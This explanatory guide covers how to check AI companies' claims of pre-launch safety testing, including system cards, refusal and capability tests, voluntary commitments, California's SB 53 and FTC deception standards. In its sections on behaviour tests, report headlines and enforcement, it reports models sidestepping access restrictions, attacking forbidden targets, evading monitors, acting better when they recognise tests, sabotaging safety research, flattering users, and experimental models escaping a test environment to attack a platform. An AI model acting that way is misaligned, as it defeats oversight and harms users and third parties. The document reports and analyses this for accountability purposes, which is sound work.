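# Checking AI companies' claims of safety testing at model launches

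## What happens between training a model and launching it

When an AI company launches a new model, it usually tells the public that it tested the model for safety first. The claim may be one sentence in a blog post or a document of several hundred pages. The company typically runs most of the tests, picks the outside testers and writes up the results. Outsiders can still check much of the claim if they know roughly how a model gets from training to the public. A claim can go wrong at several points in that process. For example, the testers may have tested an earlier version, or the company may have published its report weeks after releasing the model.

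### The order of events

A developer trains a large language model in two stages. The first, pretraining, teaches the model to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. The resulting model is knowledgeable but awkward to use. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reports that even expert testers found it hard to get the behaviour they were looking for from the raw version of GPT-4.

Post-training, the second stage, shapes how the model behaves and what it refuses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem on a faulty ChatGPT update, describes the steps. The company first trains the model on examples of ideal answers. It then has the model write its own answers, scores them on several reward signals (correctness, safety and whether users like them), and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The choice and weighting of those signals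 shape the final behaviour, so post-training the same pretrained model in two different ways can produce products that act quite differently.

The developer keeps saving the model along the way, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. A snapshot is usually a fixed, named version that users can call, though some companies also use the word for checkpoints. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 does this, and states that its results come from the final snapshots unless the text specifies otherwise. Anthropic also keeps a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Fable and Mythos are the same model with two sets of safeguards, stricter for the public and looser for vetted users. A single product name can therefore cover half a dozen versions, and a test result applies to only one of them.

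Testing starts before training ends. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls for dangerous-capability tests both during development and before deployment. It is an example of a safety framework, meaning a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. For ChatGPT models, OpenAI listed the checks as they stood in spring 2025:

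- automated question sets on mathematics, coding, chat and personality;
- hands-on sessions in which experienced staff judge how the model feels to use;
- safety tests, some of which can block a launch;
- for frontier models (those at or near the highest general capability of their time), red teaming, in which people or programs try to make the model behave harmfully;
- a trial with a small number of real users, whose reactions the company compares with those to the existing model.

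Staff may also start using the model for their own work at this point. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats this internal deployment as a separate stage between research and public release.

Some companies also bring in external testers, such as the evaluation organisations METR and Apollo Research, or the UK government's AI Security Institute. What they receive varies. OpenAI (2025) reports in the GPT-4.5 system card that METR tested an earlier checkpoint and saw a subset of the company's internal results. The same passage includes a warning that outsiders who test a fully trained model can give only limited assurances, because they could not watch it develop. Anthropic gives its external evaluators different iterations of a model, with and without harmlessness training, and says their findings contribute to the launch decision. The testing window is the time between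 the testers' first access and that decision.

The company decides whether to launch the model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold as a holistic judgement that does not rest on test scores alone. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI commits not to deploy the model without further safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, found conditions for halting a deployment in nine of twelve companies' frameworks.

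The next step is the launch, the day when people outside the company and its chosen testers can first use the model, whatever the company calls the release. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-4.5 as a "research preview". It released GPT-6 Astra in stages in September 2026, and The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations had access immediately, while paying ChatGPT users would follow within days. The earlier date is the one to use when checking a company's claims, so only testing finished by then counts as pre-deployment testing.

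The model keeps changing after launch. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness between May 2024, when the model entered ChatGPT, and early May 2025. Each update involved new post-training. The company said it describes its safety testing in system cards for "big new launches", so a live model can come to differ from the version its card describes.

### Where the safety report came from

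A developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards in a document called a model card or system card. Both are called safety reports here. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues introduced the idea in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which they presented at a conference in January 2019. They proposed a one- or two-page record to accompany any released model, and gave two modest examples, a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments. Their main worry was unequal performance. Commercial face recognition had failed on darker-skinned women, and nobody had found out until the systems were in use. So they wanted developers to break down results by groups such as age, sex and skin type, and by combinations of these. They also asked for intended uses, test data, caveats, the model's version and how it differed from earlier ones. Many later disputes have been about versions and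 the differences between them.

OpenAI's report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, set the early pattern for the much larger models that followed. A footnote cites model cards and system cards as its inspiration. The word "system" reflects a wider scope, as the report also covers usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. It still discusses bias, but adds weapons, cyberattacks and the possibility that a model might copy itself and gather resources without human help. *GPT-4*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the report's length as 60 pages.

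More than 50 outside experts helped test GPT-4 during what OpenAI described as six months of safety work. The company distinguished two versions, "GPT-4-early", which had minimal safeguards, and "GPT-4-launch". Most of the discussion of risks concerns the early version. OpenAI dated its internal adversarial testing of the launch version to 10 March, and Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*, reported the release on 14 March. The gap was only four days, but the company had also tested several similar versions before the release.

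The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that ran the self-copying tests, never had access to the final model. OpenAI disclosed this and wrote that the final model had improvements relevant to the task, and that ARC would need to test that version before anyone could reach a reliable judgement. Readers could therefore learn the limits of the evidence from the report itself, which has not been true of some later launches.

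Since then the reports have grown, but they still don't cover a common set of topics. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared documents from the leading developers and found that xAI's report on Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals, resistance to attack and dual-use risk, while Anthropic's on Claude 4.5 extended to the model's own welfare. Across 100 model cards, technical categories appeared in over 90%, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half.

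### Four kinds of test

**Refusal of harmful requests.** Testers send the model requests it should refuse, and a grading program checks the answers. A model that refused everything would get full marks, so a good report also measures how often the model helps with harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe answers on 99% of OpenAI's standard set and 85% of a harder one. It complied with only 31% of harmless requests that combined text and images.

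These figures can be used to compare two models on the same questions, but they do not measure how often a model gives bad answers in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company built its current test set around cases that earlier models handled badly. It also cautions against comparing the scores with those in older cards, because the questions and graders change.

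Testers also check how well a model's safeguards resist jailbreaking, in which the tester disguises a request or argues with the model until it complies. The result depends heavily on which attacks the tester picks. GPT-4.5 scored 99% against jailbreaks collected from human red teamers and 34% on StrongReject, an academic benchmark for which OpenAI counted only the most effective 10% of jailbreak techniques for each request. The company could accurately quote either score in a launch post.

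Test results also depend on how many attempts an attacker gets. On OpenAI's own test of hidden instructions planted in web pages and other outside material, GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of attacks, averaged per query. Gray Swan, an outside firm, used a different set of attacks, allowed up to 15 attempts per scenario, and succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases. OpenAI's jailbreak scores, on the other hand, may understate how well the public product resists attack, because OpenAI tests the model without the product's protective filters. No fixed set of attacks can show how the model will handle attacks invented later.

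**Dangerous capability tests** measure how much the model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or how much it could do unaided. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI used over 100 hacking puzzles like those in security competitions. With 12 attempts at each, the model solved 53% of the puzzles at high-school level, 16% at college level and 2% at professional level. OpenAI rated the model's cyber risk as low.

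A high score on a capability test is strong evidence that a model has the capability, but a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks it, because better prompting, tools or further training might draw out more. OpenAI calls such results a lower bound but uses some of them to help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. That is defensible only with a margin for what the testers missed. OpenAI's governance framework does call for safety margins, and readers should look for their size.

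**Behaviour.** The last group of tests checks whether a model flatters users, misreports its own work or oversteps its permissions when nobody has asked for anything harmful. In one test, OpenAI gave models simulated office tasks in which they met a warning or an access restriction. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, looked for a way round it in 64% of trials, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%.

Behaviour tests find only the problems that testers thought to look for. In April 2025 OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and it released a sycophantic update. Its tests for deception and false statements at the time mostly tracked progress and did not directly block a launch, so when a company cites a test, it is worth finding out whether a bad result could have stopped the release. A newer problem is that models sometimes recognise a test and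 may behave better because of it. OpenAI lists this as a limitation of its alignment results for Astra.

### The announcement and the report

Most people learn about a new model from the launch announcement, a web page with a few headline scores, and far fewer open the safety report. Even a LessWrong reviewer who regularly reads these reports admits in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that one has to skip parts of a 319-page report.

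The two can leave quite different impressions. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model and said users could hand it tasks with more trust than before. As evidence, it cited a new test of whether models overstep their limits when a task is difficult or impossible. It reported that, without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

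OpenAI's system card describes what appears to be the same test. The company took very hard hacking puzzles and planted an easier, forbidden target in the surrounding test equipment. Sol attacked the forbidden target 55.4% of the time at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra never did. The card cautions that a zero on two planted targets is limited evidence about other tasks, but the announcement's account of the result omits this caution. The card's opening pages also list among their main points that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, and that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instructed it to.

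Someone who read only the announcement's account of the test would therefore trust the reported zero more than OpenAI's own researchers did, though none of this makes the announcement false.

People who read the report can still be misled by its headlines. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian institute, compared system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 2026. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* cites a test by the UK institute in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic had disclosed the result, but the reviewers thought it had done so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. They saw comparable regressions in OpenAI's documents, and noted that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark scores.

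The text may also change after launch. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026, expanded its discussion of the alignment tests' limits on 9 September and corrected misconfigured health scores on 22 September. Anthropic corrected its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after describing a grading change that it had not yet applied to the published scores. Companies deserve credit for making such corrections openly, but anyone checking what a company told the public at launch still needs the original copy.

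### Questions to put to a launch claim

1. What had the company promised to test and publish, and what did the law require of it?
2. What would have to be true for the company's sentence about testing to be true?
3. Could the public read a safety report on launch day? If not, how long was the reporting delay, the number of days until one appeared?
4. If no report appeared at all, what reason did the company give?
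5. Did the testers have the version that the public received, or an earlier checkpoint?
6. Did the advertised scores and rankings come from the released version?
7. Who tested the model, for how long, and with what access?
8. If something went wrong afterwards, what did the company admit about its testing?

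## What companies have promised or must publish by law

Anyone checking a launch claim needs to know which rules applied to the company on the day of the launch. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta have all made voluntary commitments to governments, and each has published its own safety framework. Since January 2026, a California law has also required the largest developers to publish certain facts at launch and to follow their own frameworks.

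### The White House commitments of July 2023

EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists the seven companies that made the first set of promises to the Biden administration: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI did not sign, so it can't be held to these promises.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) opens with the broad principle that companies have a duty to make sure their products are safe before releasing them to the public, by testing them, letting outsiders test them and publishing the results. The numbered commitments that follow are narrower. On testing, the companies commit to "internal and external red-teaming" and to drawing on independent experts "for all major public releases of new models within scope". They agree to give significant attention to biological,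 chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, tool use, self-copying and bias.

The testing commitment doesn't specify when testing must happen. But the reporting commitment refers to adversarial testing that companies conduct to judge a model's "fitness for deployment", which only makes sense before release. A company that brought in its outside experts a week after launch would therefore have a weak case that it had kept even the letter of the testing commitment.

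The companies commit to publishing reports "for all new significant model public releases within scope". A report should cover safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and adversarial testing results. Companies may withhold results on dangerous capabilities if disclosing them would be irresponsible. The text sets no deadline for the reports and does not require companies to name their outside testers.

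"Within scope" is the phrase most open to dispute. The commitments cover only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the examples of that frontier include GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. If "current" means July 2023, nearly every later flagship is in scope, but if it means the day of each release, a strong model that trails a rival's is not. The named examples favour the first reading. "Major" and "significant" are also open to dispute, since a company can describe a cheaper variant or an update as neither.

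The announcement also omits principles for release decisions, according to *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. A company could therefore find something alarming in its tests, report it and launch anyway without breaking the promise.

The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. A company that wanted to drop the commitments could now cite California's law, although that law leaves out much of what they cover, including bias and privacy.

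### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all signed the second set of commitments. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists them among 16 organisations.

This text is firmer on timing. The signatories commit to assess the risks of their frontier models "including before deploying that model or system", and the words "as appropriate" apply only to assessments before and during training. They also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, with thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. Unlike the White House text, this one commits them not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds.

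The Seoul text has looser requirements for outside evaluation. Companies should consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate", and they must explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and others take part in assessing risks. A company could satisfy the second requirement by writing "nobody outside took part". It would still have to explain how that fits with another passage, in which the signatories affirm their commitment to current best practices, including external red teaming for severe and novel threats.

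The best practices include publicly reporting a model's capabilities and limitations. In a separate paragraph, companies also promise to be open about how they are carrying out their commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company decides for itself whether these exceptions apply. Neither passage sets a date for publication, which matters for complaints about late reports, such as the one British lawmakers sent to Google in 2025.

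The commitments cover only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This standard rises as the most advanced models improve, and a company can say that its new model is not a frontier model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. The signatories may also change their approach if they explain the changes publicly.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. *California Senate Bill 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. This threshold is clearer than "the most advanced models", but outsiders can rarely check whether a model meets it because developers seldom publish how much computing power they used. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates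 together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new frontier model. The permitted reporting delay is therefore zero days. The basic report gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarise:

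- its assessments of catastrophic risk under its own framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part;
- the other steps it took to follow the framework for this model.

A system card that contains all this is enough. The company does not have to name its outside testers, and if it used none, it can say so.

The required assessments cover only catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A company can therefore comply without publishing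 anything about flattery, bias or everyday refusals.

Under the law, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, even if it calls the release a preview. The law excludes access whose primary purpose is developing or evaluating the model, so sending a checkpoint to METR for testing does not count as deployment.

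The launch-day deadline also applies to a "substantially modified version" of an existing model. The law does not define this phrase, but it requires each large developer to describe in its framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new disclosure. A company that updates a live model every few weeks therefore has some say in which updates need a report, and its framework is the first place to check when a report seems to be missing.

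SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such a statement about whether they are following their frameworks. As worded, the ban covers blog posts and interviews as well as formal documents. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An analysis by the California Assembly lists this exemption among the amendments that narrowed the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million.

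Large developers, and only they, can be penalized up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if they fail to publish a required document, make a forbidden statement or fail to follow their own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, though a watchdog can complain.

Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. They may also change their frameworks, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Judging a launch therefore requires the version in force on that day.

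### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Two more state laws take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. New York's fines go up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 is similar, but from 2028 it also requires an annual independent audit of large frontier developers. California's SB 53 doesn't require an audit, so the public there depends largely on the company's own account.

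Federal law could displace all of these requirements. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reported in November that a comprehensive AI bill was before Congress but had not passed.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The code's safety chapter calls for a Model Report on each such model, setting out the company's risk assessment and safeguards. The company sends the report to the European Commission's AI Office by the time it places the model on the EU market. A company acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report without delay.

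The Code calls for companies to publish only a summary of the Model Report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the lack of a public European report on launch day is not evidence of a breach. OpenAI and Google signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, but the AI Act still applies to it.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

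The first public dispute under SB 53 began about five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and published its safety report the same day. The complaint was that OpenAI had violated the law's requirement that large developers follow their own frameworks.

OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that this was the first launch it had treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold, but took the precaution because it could not rule out the possibility. It put in place safeguards against misuse of the model for hacking, such as monitoring and identity checks for some users.

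*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the framework also calls for special safeguards at this level against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that the framework required these safeguards and said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the launch.

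OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In its view, the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company had included this explanation in the system card. It said the model had not shown such autonomy, citing indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

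The critics disputed both parts of this reply. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

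The system card contains evidence for each side. In simulated attacks on computer networks, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 80% of the scenarios, against 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Apollo Research found that the model was better at sabotage than its predecessors, and warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based on a model's inability to do harm. But Apollo's sabotage tasks were short, and the model solved none of the challenges in a separate test of multi-stage attacks by the security firm Irregular. A model can also improve at working alone and still fall short of whatever level the framework refers to.

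The weakest part of OpenAI's argument is its inconsistent treatment of uncertainty. OpenAI assumed that the model might be dangerous at hacking because it could not rule this out. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for autonomy, but there it relied on indirect evidence to conclude that the safeguards were unnecessary. It would have applied them if it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about hacking.

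The legal question still depends on what the framework meant before the launch. If the card only explained an existing rule, OpenAI may have complied. If it changed the rule, OpenAI had 30 days to publish the modified framework and a justification, and it would also have to show that the old version had permitted the launch.

### What California has done since

The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. By early December 2026 it had announced no action under SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex. It may have investigated the complaint and found no violation, may still be investigating, or may never have started.

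The Midas Project has since made a second complaint, which is easier for outsiders to check. In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the framework commits the company to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers.

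OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It called the older Preparedness Framework, under which it did publish results for these models, the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explains how its practices fit specific regulations. But the Midas Project points out that the older framework does not assess loss of control. If OpenAI assigned the tiers, SB 53 required it to summarise the results at launch, and if it did not, it seems to have departed from its own framework. Its best defence is probably that the results it published cover the same risks, but that is hard to maintain for loss of control.

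California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but over a different matter. In July, experimental OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. The state opened a formal investigation, and the California Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena at the end of September in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The caption of the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, but not SB 53.

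One likely reason is that SB 53 did not cover the attack, an omission that the state senator Scott Wiener called a mistake, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under the statute, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Other incidents count only if they involve stolen or altered model weights that lead to death or injury, actual harm from a catastrophic risk, or deception of the developer that materially increases such a risk. In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against the bill, asked California to also require monitoring of models during training and testing, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

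The lawsuit still matters for launch claims because the state is using ordinary consumer law to challenge a company's public assurances about testing. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, when it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Barmann reported that an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

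### How one launch can break a promise, a law, both or neither

Suppose a large frontier developer has signed both sets of commitments and launches its most powerful model in California in March 2026. The developer carries out the risk tests that its framework requires before launch, but the framework does not promise outside testing. The outcome depends on what else the developer does.

| What the company does | White House and Seoul commitments | SB 53 |
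|---|---|---|
| Brings in outside testers before launch and publishes a full report on launch day | Kept | Kept |
| Tests alone, and reports on launch day that no outsiders took part | Broken: both sets include external red teaming | Kept: the company must report the extent of outside involvement, which can be none |
| Brings in outside testers before launch, but publishes the report three weeks later | Arguably kept: neither text sets a deadline | Broken: the report was due by launch |
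| Brings in outside testers before launch, but never publishes a report | Broken: both sets include public reporting | Broken |

Whether the same conduct breaks a commitment or a law depends on the date, the company and the model. A three-week delay in March 2025 would have broken no California law, because SB 53 was not yet in force. For xAI, only the Seoul commitments count in the middle column. A company could release a model without a report and break neither the commitments nor SB 53 if the model was trained with less computing power than the legal threshold and was much less capable than the best available.

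GPT-5.3-Codex does not fit neatly into any row, because OpenAI published on time and the dispute is about safeguards. If the Midas Project is right about the framework, OpenAI broke SB 53 and arguably its Seoul commitment to accountable risk management, but it broke neither if OpenAI is right.

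## What a sentence about "extensive" or "rigorous" testing asserts

OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) states on its first page that the company carried out "extensive safety evaluations" before it released the model, and that these revealed no significant increase in risk over "existing models".

"Extensive" has no agreed meaning, so nobody can check the claim as it stands. The tests it refers to also change over time. OpenAI noted in its later card for GPT-5.1 that it had added mental health to its standard pre-launch tests, including cases where users show signs of delusions or psychosis. "Rigorous", as in Google's phrase "rigorous safety checks", is stronger because it describes how good the tests were, not only how many there were.

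Splitting the sentence into answerable questions is more useful. Which model did the company test? Which tests were run, when, and by whom? What were the results, and how did they affect the decision to launch?

### The GPT-4.5 sentence in parts

| Question | OpenAI's sentence | What the rest of the card adds |
|---|---|---|
| Which model? | GPT-4.5 | Dangerous-capability tests on early checkpoints, then an automated round on the launched model; no exact version for the refusal tests |
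| What tests? | "Extensive" ones | Named tests with scores, on refusals, jailbreaks, false statements, bias and dangerous capabilities |
| When? | Before deployment | Some during training and some after it, without dates |
| Who ran them? | "We" | Mostly OpenAI, with some work by Apollo Research and METR |
| What result? | No significant increase in risk | Scores beside those of older models, but no definition of "significant" |
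| What effect on the decision? | No answer | An overall rating of "medium" from the Safety Advisory Group |

The card is strongest on the tests themselves. It shows that OpenAI chose not to do new human red teaming, though many readers would assume that people had spent time attacking the new model. OpenAI instead reused two sets of attacks that it had built while testing o3-mini, a small reasoning model, and deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. It explained that no model had yet mastered them. GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe answers on 51% of one set and 46% of the other, slightly better than GPT-4o. The introduction to the chapter says that results from an "external red teaming campaign" will follow, but the card contains no such results unless OpenAI meant the work by Apollo and METR.

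Outside testers' work is often hard to judge from a company's report. *Audit Cards* (2025), a review of evaluation reports, found that most of them left out the testers' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had, and it proposes a standard format for reporting this information. OpenAI did better on access by disclosing that METR had an earlier checkpoint for seven days.

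The result is harder to interpret because "existing models" could mean several things. On SecureBio's virology questions, GPT-4.5 scored 15 percentage points higher than GPT-4o and about the same as o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. On StrongReject, a test of resistance to jailbreaks, it scored 34%, close to GPT-4o's 37% and far below o1's 87%. Someone could argue from these two tests that GPT-4.5 posed more risk than either model. OpenAI may have had good reasons to disagree, as GPT-4.5 did worse than o1 on other biology tests, but it did not explain in the card how it weighed the results.

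Persuasion is another awkward case. In a simulated con, GPT-4.5 got another model to hand over money in 57% of conversations, more often than any other model in the comparison. Its strategy was to ask for just $2 or $3, so it collected less in total than deep research. OpenAI rated GPT-4.5's persuasion risk as medium. Samadi (2026) reports in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that GPT-4o had received the same rating, so the rating stayed the same while the scores went up. OpenAI's best answer is that real-world persuasion also depends on how people target and spread the messages, which these games do not measure.

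Under the rule in the web version, OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card*, the company could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place, so a "high" rating would have stopped the release. The card does not show which test scores would have produced a "high" rating.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) sets out a checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests. It asks for the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, the time allowed for interpreting results before deployment, and the findings that would prove the company's conclusion wrong. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that none gave concrete conditions that would have overturned its conclusions.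 The checklist grades only the reporting, so a company could meet every criterion and still have run poor tests or released a dangerous model.

In its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI wrote that "very significant increases" in bad behaviour were unlikely at the values it had observed on its deception tests, and that a more substantial deterioration would have led it to investigate further. OpenAI gave no figure for "more substantial", but readers can at least see which results it based its judgement on.

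### Google's sentence about Gemini 2.0 Flash

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash in December 2024. *Introducing Gemini 2.0* (Pichai, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu, 2024), a joint announcement by the heads of Google and Google DeepMind, said the company was "performing extensive risk assessments and safety and assurance evaluations". It added that Google had worked with its Responsibility and Safety Committee, an internal review group, to identify and understand potential risks.

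The post answers far fewer of the same questions. The sentence covers Gemini 2.0 Flash and several research prototypes together, so readers cannot tell which tests involved the model they could now use. It is also in the present tense, so read literally, it would be true even if most of the testing had not yet been done. The post mentions "external experts" without naming them, and it does not state what the committee concluded or whether it could have stopped the launch. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) looked for the evidence behind the review and found that the post disclosed no concrete safety findings, detailed red-teaming procedures or benchmarks.

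Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card*, published in April 2025, states that the company ran evaluations and red teaming "prior to release" and that its internal review group made the release decisions. It does not specify whether "release" means the experimental launch in December 2024 or the general release that followed. Compared with Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rate of policy violations on automated tests fell by 1 percentage point for text and rose by 1.5 points for questions about images. Google called the overall rates low but did not publish them. A rise of 1.5 points would more than double a rate of 1%, but would be a small increase on a rate of 30%. The card also mentions tests for dangerous capabilities but does not give the results.

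### How a true sentence can mislead

Everything in both companies' sentences may be true. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines "paltering" as actively using true statements to create a false impression, and distinguishes it from lying by omission, which is passively leaving out relevant information. A company palters if it announces that "outside experts tested the model", hoping people will picture weeks of work, when the experts had one afternoon. It misleads by omission if it publishes the tests that went well and leaves out one that went badly.

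Readers can also reach a false conclusion when the company isn't trying to mislead them. "No significant increase in risk" compares a new model with older ones, but readers can easily take it to mean "safe". If the older models were easy to misuse, the new one can be just as easy to misuse and the sentence will still be true.

A statement that testing "did not find" a capability is also weaker than it sounds, because the result depends on the test. Reed and colleagues describe how o1 and o3 both scored 59% when OpenAI gave them virology questions that each had one correct option. SecureBio, which had created the questions, later ran its recommended version, in which a model must identify every correct option. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, a real improvement that did not show up in the easier format. OpenAI used the same easier format for GPT-4.5, so the similar scores there are weak evidence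 that its abilities had not grown.

### The FTC's test of deception

Outsiders seldom know what a company intended, so a workable standard has to look at the likely effect on readers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has one. Under the FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a company deceives when:

- it makes a statement, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead;
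- a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances would be misled;
- the point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does.

The FTC judges an advertisement by its overall impression, so accurate small print may not correct a false headline. If reasonable people could take a claim in two ways and one is false, the seller is responsible for the false one. But the FTC generally ignores boasts that nobody takes seriously, and it does not treat every omission as deceptive, even when the missing information would have been useful.

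Under the FTC's *Policy Statement Regarding Advertising Substantiation*, a firm that advertises "tests prove" must have at least the level of support it advertises before it makes the claim. A later FTC guide for advertisers, *Dietary Supplements*, adds that "university studies prove" probably implies that the studies were methodologically sound.

Suppose a company announces a model, Larch 2, with this sentence: "Before today's launch, Larch 2 underwent rigorous safety testing by our own teams and independent experts." The company's teams ran a full set of tests on the final version. The independent experts had three days with an earlier checkpoint and told the company they could not reach a conclusion. The company discloses this on page 40 of its safety report.

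The sentence fails the test, although a defender could say that each word is accurate because the experts did test a version of Larch 2. An ordinary customer would reasonably take it to mean that the experts had examined something very close to the released model and were satisfied, and the company knows they were not satisfied. Next to "independent experts", the word "rigorous" reads as a factual claim about the testing rather than a harmless boast. The claim is also material, because the FTC treats claims that significantly involve safety as material. Page 40 is unlikely to correct the customer's impression, since few customers will read that far.
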